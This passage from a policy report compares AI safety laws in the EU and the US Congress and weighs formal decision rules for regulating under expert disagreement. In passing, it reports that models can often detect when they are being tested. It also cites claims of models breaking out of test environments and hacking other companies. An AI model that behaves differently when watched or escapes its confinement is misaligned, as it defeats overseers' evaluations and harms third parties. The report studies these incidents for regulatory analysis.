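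Suppose the published reports show which view is right and the legislature immediately adopts the best policy. If the three views have equal weight, starting with disclosure does better than permanent testing duties only if this happens within the first quarter of the period. A legislature that needs years to respond would lose most of the benefit. Legislatures could also adopt disclosure and testing duties together.

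Evidence from tests may also be ambiguous because, as Bommasani and colleagues note, models can often detect when they are being tested. Incident reports avoid this problem but show only what has already gone wrong. From January 2027, California's emergency services office must publish a yearly summary of reported incidents, which should give a first indication of whether the law produces useful information.

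### The European Union's duties and code

The EU's AI Act requires more than disclosure. It presumes that a general-purpose model carries "systemic risk" if its training used more than 10²⁵ operations, a tenth of the American states' threshold. Developers must then test the model, assess and reduce its systemic risks, protect it from theft and report serious incidents. Fines can reach 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

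The Act defines risk as the combination of the probability of a harm and its severity. These are the two inputs to an expected-loss calculation, but the Act gives no method for choosing a probability when experts disagree.

A voluntary code of practice, published in July 2025, offers developers one way to show that they comply. Developers who sign it define levels of risk in advance, mainly by what a model can do, and decide which levels are acceptable, with a safety margin. They agree to proceed only if the risks are acceptable, which resembles satisficing. The code also cites the precautionary principle for cases where scientific data don't allow a full assessment of a systemic risk, but it doesn't turn the principle into a formula such as maximin. Developers propose their own levels and margins, so two companies with different views of the danger could set different limits, subject to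 the regulator's scrutiny.

The duties began to apply to new models in August 2025, and the European Commission gained the power to enforce them in August 2026. Models already on the market have until August 2027 to comply. In November 2025 the Commission proposed delaying other parts of the Act, mainly its rules for high-risk uses of AI, but it did not propose changing these dates.

### Bills before the US Congress

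American federal proposals became much stricter during 2026. In June, Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan released a draft of the Great American AI Act. The Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* notes that this followed the passage of a frontier-model safety bill in Illinois. The draft could have overridden three state laws on frontier developers, according to DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026).

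The two representatives followed it in July with the FRONTIER Act, whose duties increased with the developer's size, according to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026). Anyone training a model with more than 10²⁶ operations would have had to publish reports and disclose incidents. Companies with $50 million in revenue and $1 billion in AI development spending over three years would also have needed annual independent audits, according to *Congress Moves at Tech Pace*. The bill included an emergency power and would still have overridden some state rules.

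By September, Senate negotiators wanted a bill that would impose a duty of care on AI companies, let the government block unsafe models, and override state laws (Stan, 2026, *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*). At the start of December, Congress had three major proposals, which *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares. All three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department and let the government block dangerous models, and none would override stronger state laws.

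| | Revised FRONTIER Act | MONITOR Act | Draft SAFE AI Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Release of a model | No binding federal safety standards, but a power to block | Approval required first | Must meet federal safety standards, with a power to block |
| Evaluators | Independent organisations | Independent organisations | Government staff inside the companies |
| Limits on the growth of capabilities | No direct provision | No direct provision | Regulator can require them |

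The SAFE AI Act would also make developers liable for unintended actions their models take against third parties, a provision Hashim and colleagues call ambitious. It would let the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a federal office that evaluates AI, require companies to limit how quickly capabilities grow or how much they invest in developing them. CAISI could also require meaningful human oversight, which would in effect let it ban fully automated AI research.

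None of the three was law on 4 December. Hashim and colleagues report that the White House had separately given frontier developers until 31 December to hire external safety auditors. They describe the MONITOR Act as formalising the administration's existing approach to approving models.

The MONITOR Act differs from the other two bills in what happens when evaluators can't agree. Unresolved doubt keeps a model off the market if it needs approval, but may let it through if the government only has the power to block it. As in bargaining between worldviews, the default favours one side before anyone has discussed the evidence.

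In their public statements, the sponsors said little about expert disagreement. Senator Schiff wrote in *With AI Rapidly Evolving, Congress Cannot Afford to Sit on its Hands* (2026) that AI experts and executives were delivering "a clear message" about serious threats. He introduced the MONITOR Act on 3 December, according to Targeted News Service. In a November release from her office, *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026), Rep. Sara Jacobs mentioned models that had broken out of test environments and hacked other companies. Her co-sponsor Don Beyer cited recent incidents and a "growing chorus of warnings from experts".

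These statements fit maximin, but they would fit expected-value reasoning just as well if the sponsors simply believe the more worried experts.

Incidents are evidence, but how much they count depends on how likely they were under each view. Suppose an escape from a test environment had an 80% chance under the 25% view and a 40% chance under each of the other two. If the three views started with equal weight, the escape would raise the weight on the 25% view from a third to a half, and the average estimate from 9.4% to 13.3%. Testing duties would still be the best option. If the escape had been equally likely under all three views, the weights and the average would stay the same, however alarming it was.

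Timing is a weakness of the SAFE AI Act. The emergency power would start almost immediately, but most other measures would not take effect for 18 months, which means mid-2028 at the earliest. If the AI Futures Project's forecast for 2027 is right, the limits on automated research might take effect after the event they are meant to control.

A narrower proposal in Congress would also mainly produce evidence. According to the Office of Rep. Whitesides, the Self-Improving AI Monitoring Act would direct CAISI to track how far AI systems can research and develop their successors. Both sides could use that information, since much of their disagreement is about the speed of progress.

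### Catastrophes in US regulatory analysis

Once a law passes, agencies often have to write detailed rules and justify them. Since 2003, US agencies have done this using Circular A-4, the White House Office of Management and Budget's guidance on cost-benefit analysis. *Catastrophic uncertainty and regulatory impact analysis* (Farber, 2022) examines the circular's advice for risks that nobody can quantify.

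If studies give very different results, the circular lets an agency present several plausible scenarios without probabilities, along with any information about which is most likely. It also tells the agency to consider more research before issuing a regulation when uncertainty significantly affects the conclusion. Farber, a law professor, complains that it doesn't explain how to build the scenarios or what to do with the results. An agency following it would have no rule for choosing among the scenarios.

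The passage also leans towards delay. It recommends gathering more information, especially when a rule involves irreversible or large upfront investments. This protects against regulating too early, but a catastrophe that happens during the research is also irreversible.

Farber proposes adding formal methods to the guidance. He likes the α-maxmin rule, which weighs the best case against the worst, because it needs only simple arithmetic. Officials would answer three questions:

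1. What is the best outcome plausible enough to consider?
2. What is the worst?
3. How pessimistic should they be in weighing the two?

He gives an example in which the expected harm from a decision is $1 billion under one model and $10 billion under another. Suppose a rule costing $6 billion would prevent the harm entirely. Ignoring risk aversion within each model, the harm is valued at $(1 + 9α) billion, so the rule is worth adopting if α is above about 0.56. An official would have to state that figure openly, and legislators or journalists could question it.

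Farber thinks the smooth ambiguity rule is harder to apply because an agency needs a weight for each probability distribution. He also recommends robust decision making, and considers maximin too crude when precautions are expensive. But he defends some aversion to ambiguity. When two models of the same process give completely different answers, he argues, people probably don't understand the process, and the true answer may be one that neither model gives. This is a better reason for caution than discomfort with unknown odds, though an agency can't use it to decide how cautious to be.

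The hardest judgement in Farber's proposal comes in the first two questions. An official who decides that a 25% risk is not "plausible enough" has nearly made the decision before choosing α. Farber would make agencies explain such choices, following the federal rules then in force for environmental impact statements. Those rules required agencies to say what information was missing and why it mattered, and to consider unlikely catastrophes when credible science supported the possibility.

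The Biden administration issued a new version of the guidance, Circular A-4, in November 2023. An executive order in January 2025 directed officials to revoke it and restore the 2003 version that Farber had criticised. Also in 2025, the White House withdrew the environmental rules he wanted to use as a model.

### Whether any legislature has used a formal rule

There appears to be no published case of a legislature choosing an AI law by maximin, minimax regret or any other formal rule. Agencies have come closer to using such rules on other subjects. Britain's electricity planners calculate regrets, and the US Bureau of Reclamation tested its options for the Colorado River across hundreds of possible flows. Both had a measurable goal and a model that most parties would use.

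A legislature has neither, and its members can vote for the same bill for different reasons. Even if every member followed a rule, the result of the vote might not match any of their rules.

A legislature could still ask its research service or a regulator to apply a rule and then decide how far to follow the answer. To show that this had happened, the public record would need to contain:

- The range of probabilities the analysts considered, and their reasons for excluding others.
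- The options they compared, including no new law, with the estimated cost and effect of each.
- The rule and any parameter such as α, with proof that somebody had fixed them before seeing the results.
- The calculation itself, and the estimates that would have changed the choice.

A preamble that mentions uncertainty or precaution would not show which decision rule lawmakers used, because it could accompany almost any policy. The rule also can't be inferred from the law itself, because different reasoning can lead to the same vote. In the worked case, a vote for testing duties is consistent with minimax regret, with averaging the three views, and with believing the expert who said 3%.
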